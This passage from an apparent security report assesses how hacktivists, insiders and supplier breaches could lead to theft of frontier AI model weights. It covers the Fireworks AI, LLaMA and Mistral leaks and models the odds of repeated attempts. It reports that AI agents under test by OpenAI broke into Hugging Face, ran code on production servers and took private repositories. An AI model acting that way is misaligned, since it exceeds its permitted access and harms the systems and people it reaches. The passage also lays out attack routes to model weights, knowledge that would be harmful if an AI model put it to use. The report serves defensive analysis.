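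Lapsus$, a loose group that included British teenagers, shows what people with modest technical skills can achieve by recruiting insiders. In March 2022 it openly advertised for employees of telecoms and software companies who would sell access. That month Microsoft confirmed the group had used one compromised account to take some of Microsoft's source code. Microsoft did not say an insider had supplied the account, and Lapsus$ wanted money and attention more than political change. But Nevo and colleagues list Microsoft among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

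A developer can fully meet SL2 and still have little protection against an employee who already has access to the weights. SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders, and its requirement for a second person's approval applies to trusted staff as well as intruders. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues listed insider threat programmes among the urgent measures that frontier developers had not yet fully implemented.

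The ASL-3 standard in Anthropic's 2025 policy did not cover threats from sophisticated insiders, the people most able to help a hacktivist group. Controls such as two-party approval would still hinder them.

In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic recommends a more demanding goal for the whole industry. Once AI can dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not use that AI to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff, which might catch someone copying weights.

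### Breaches through suppliers

A thief can exploit suppliers whose software or equipment offers a way into the developer's network, or suppliers that hold the developer's data. RAND gives an OC3 operation a score of 4 for compromising services and equipment, but only 2 for getting information from a vendor that has access to it. For OC2, the scores are 2 and 1.

The October 2026 breaches at Fireworks AI, which runs openly available models for other companies, involved both. On October 6, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the intruder read settings for customers' evaluation jobs, including keys and access tokens the customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got the credentials, so the case doesn't show whether an OC2 operation could have done the same.

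On November 9, Fireworks said the intruder had reached secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts. It had said at first that it had no evidence of access to customers' models. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, connects the November 9 finding to the early October breach.

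"Incomplete" could mean that some files were missing, in which case the model generally wouldn't run, or that training had not finished. A snapshot from partway through training often does run, though less well than the final model. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news summary of the bulletin, takes it to mean unfinished models. Access to the files doesn't prove that anyone copied them. Because Fireworks specialises in open models, the weights probably belonged to customers' adaptations of models that anyone can download. Nothing public suggests that the files included a closed frontier model.

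The attackers seem to have wanted access to models rather than the weights. Fireworks links the criminal group behind the early October breach to "LLMjacking", the theft and resale of access to language models. Greig reports that Google's incident responders have seen such attacks cost some victims more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. A stolen key lets a criminal's customers use a model on somebody else's account, so the criminal doesn't need to copy the weights or pay for the computers to run them. A hacktivist group with the same access would probably have looked harder for files to publish.

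Fireworks said less about who was behind the second breach, on October 24, when intruders got in through a cloud provider. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

Three Fireworks customers have traced incidents of their own to the company:

| Customer | What the attackers reached |
|---|---|
| Uber | Driver's licence data, which they read with Fireworks' valid credentials without setting off Uber's alerts |
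| Notion | Chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces |
| Cursor | Records of coding agents' work, which contained further credentials |

Arghire (2026) reports the Notion figure in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* and adds that most of the transcripts could not be linked to a particular workspace. David warns that the companies' statements do not confirm that one intrusion caused all three incidents.

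The case of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, is the most relevant to a frontier developer. Credentials in Cursor's records led to a tampered version of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cursor's marketplace served it for about 11 hours on October 29, just over three weeks after Fireworks first noticed the misuse. Programmers install such extensions on the machines where they write code. If an engineer at a frontier developer installed one, the attacker could get a foothold on that engineer's laptop without attacking the developer directly.

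That would still be only a foothold, because the attacker would have to get past the controls between a laptop and the weights. To skip those controls, the attacker would need to break into a supplier that stores the weights. For closed frontier models, the likeliest such suppliers are the large cloud companies that run the models for customers, and they should be much harder to break into than Fireworks was. A developer that keeps unfinished models on machines rented from a smaller provider would have a weakness more like the one at Fireworks.

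Attacks on suppliers were common in late 2026. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers were harvesting AI access tokens and using AI-assisted tools to automate attacks.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which stores model files for many organisations, and ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios lists credentials and internal data among what they accessed, but not model weights. Hacktivists don't control agents of that kind, so the breach is better evidence of how exposed a major store of model files was than of what hacktivists could do.

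### Copies that leaked without a break-in

Neither of the two leaks that RAND cites required anyone to defeat a developer's security. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and Meta could not recall the copies. Whoever posted the link was presumably an approved researcher or had got the files from one.

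In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. RAND counts only one of the two leaks as certain, perhaps partly because Mensch described the model as old.

Neither leaker needed even the skills of an OC1 operation. RAND's tiers don't fit such people well, because a licensed researcher or a customer's employee has the weights but no access to the developer's network. In 2023, a hacktivist could have applied to Meta for LLaMA and published the weights without any hacking.

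Both models were also small enough to move easily. The largest LLaMA model was about 130 gigabytes, which takes under three hours to copy over a steady connection of 100 megabits per second. The leaked Mistral model had 70 billion parameters and would have been about 140 gigabytes at full precision, but the leaked files were compressed versions. The largest was about 50 gigabytes and would have taken just over an hour to copy at that speed. Compressed by the same ratio, a two-terabyte frontier model would shrink to about 700 gigabytes, though it might lose some quality.

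This route is mostly closed for the best models because their developers sell access through a service and don't send customers the files. An SL2 developer deals with spare copies inside the company by keeping all copies on a few monitored systems. That control doesn't cover a copy that a partner holds under contract, so the partner's employees have to be as trustworthy as the developer's own.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey commissioned by governments, found no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is consistent with RAND's count, because RAND counted leaks. The people who leaked the LLaMA and Mistral files broke the terms under which they or others had received them, and nobody is known to have broken into either developer to get them.

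| Case | How the files became exposed | Weights involved |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Apparently through someone with approved access | Complete |
| Mistral, January 2024 | Through an employee of an early-access customer | Complete but compressed |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's agents broke in | None reported |
| Fireworks, October 2026 | Intruders misused internal credentials | Incomplete weights from a few customers |

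Of the later cases, the intrusion at Fireworks comes closest to a weight theft, though it is unclear whether the intruders copied the weights. As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no confirmed theft of a complete frontier model by an outsider.

The lack of a known theft is better evidence about hacktivists than about spies. Nevo and colleagues note that most advanced persistent threats go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts they consulted knew of state attacks that never became public. A spy service could therefore already have a frontier model's weights, but a theft by hacktivists would probably have become public.

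### Many weak attempts

Even a group with poor odds might succeed if it keeps trying. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

An OC2 operation had a 10.5% chance of completing the three-step theft from an average company. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.895^10, or about 67%, and seven attempts would be enough for better than even odds. The table compares these results with those for two lower values of *p*.

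| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 67% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

On these figures, a developer that many groups attacked could take little comfort from their low tier. But 67% is much too high for ten attempts by one group on one developer, because those attempts aren't independent: the group brings the same skills against the same defences each time. A group that can't get past the hardware keys on its first attempt probably won't on its tenth.

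Suppose that 15% of companies have a weakness the group can exploit, and that each attempt on one of them succeeds 70% of the time. Attempts on the other 85% always fail. For a company picked at random, the chance of success on the first attempt is 0.15 × 0.7, which is again 10.5%. Ten attempts on that company raise the chance only to about 15%, because repeated attempts help only if the company has the weakness.

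Attempts also affect one another. A failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can reset passwords and close the route. It may also teach the attackers something, as when the Cyber Partisans returned to Aeroflot through the supplier they had used before. Later attempts are harder if the developer learns faster than the group, as a frontier developer with a full-time security team should.

The attempts would be closer to independent if different groups made them against different developers, but only a few companies hold frontier weights. An OC2 attempt takes about one person-month, so ten would take one volunteer most of a year. AI agents greatly reduce the labor per attempt, but a thousand runs of the same model are likely to miss the same things.

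The chance per attempt is also far lower at SL3. If an intruder had a 30% chance of getting past each of that level's two independent layers, the 10.5% would fall to 10.5% × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 1%. Even that is probably too high for an OC2 group, because the last of the three steps was finding a less secure copy, and a developer at SL3 shouldn't have one. The chance of success over ten attempts would then be at most about 10%, and less if the attempts weren't independent.

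The formula fits insiders better than repeated hacking, because employees decide largely independently of each other. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who can read the weights has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. With 1,000 such people, the yearly chance of a leak is about 9.5%, and with 30 it is 0.3%. Reducing access therefore protects a developer even if it can't tell which employees might sympathise with a cause. Employees aren't fully independent, though, and a decision that angered much of the staff, such as an unpopular military contract, could make many of them more likely to leak at the same time.
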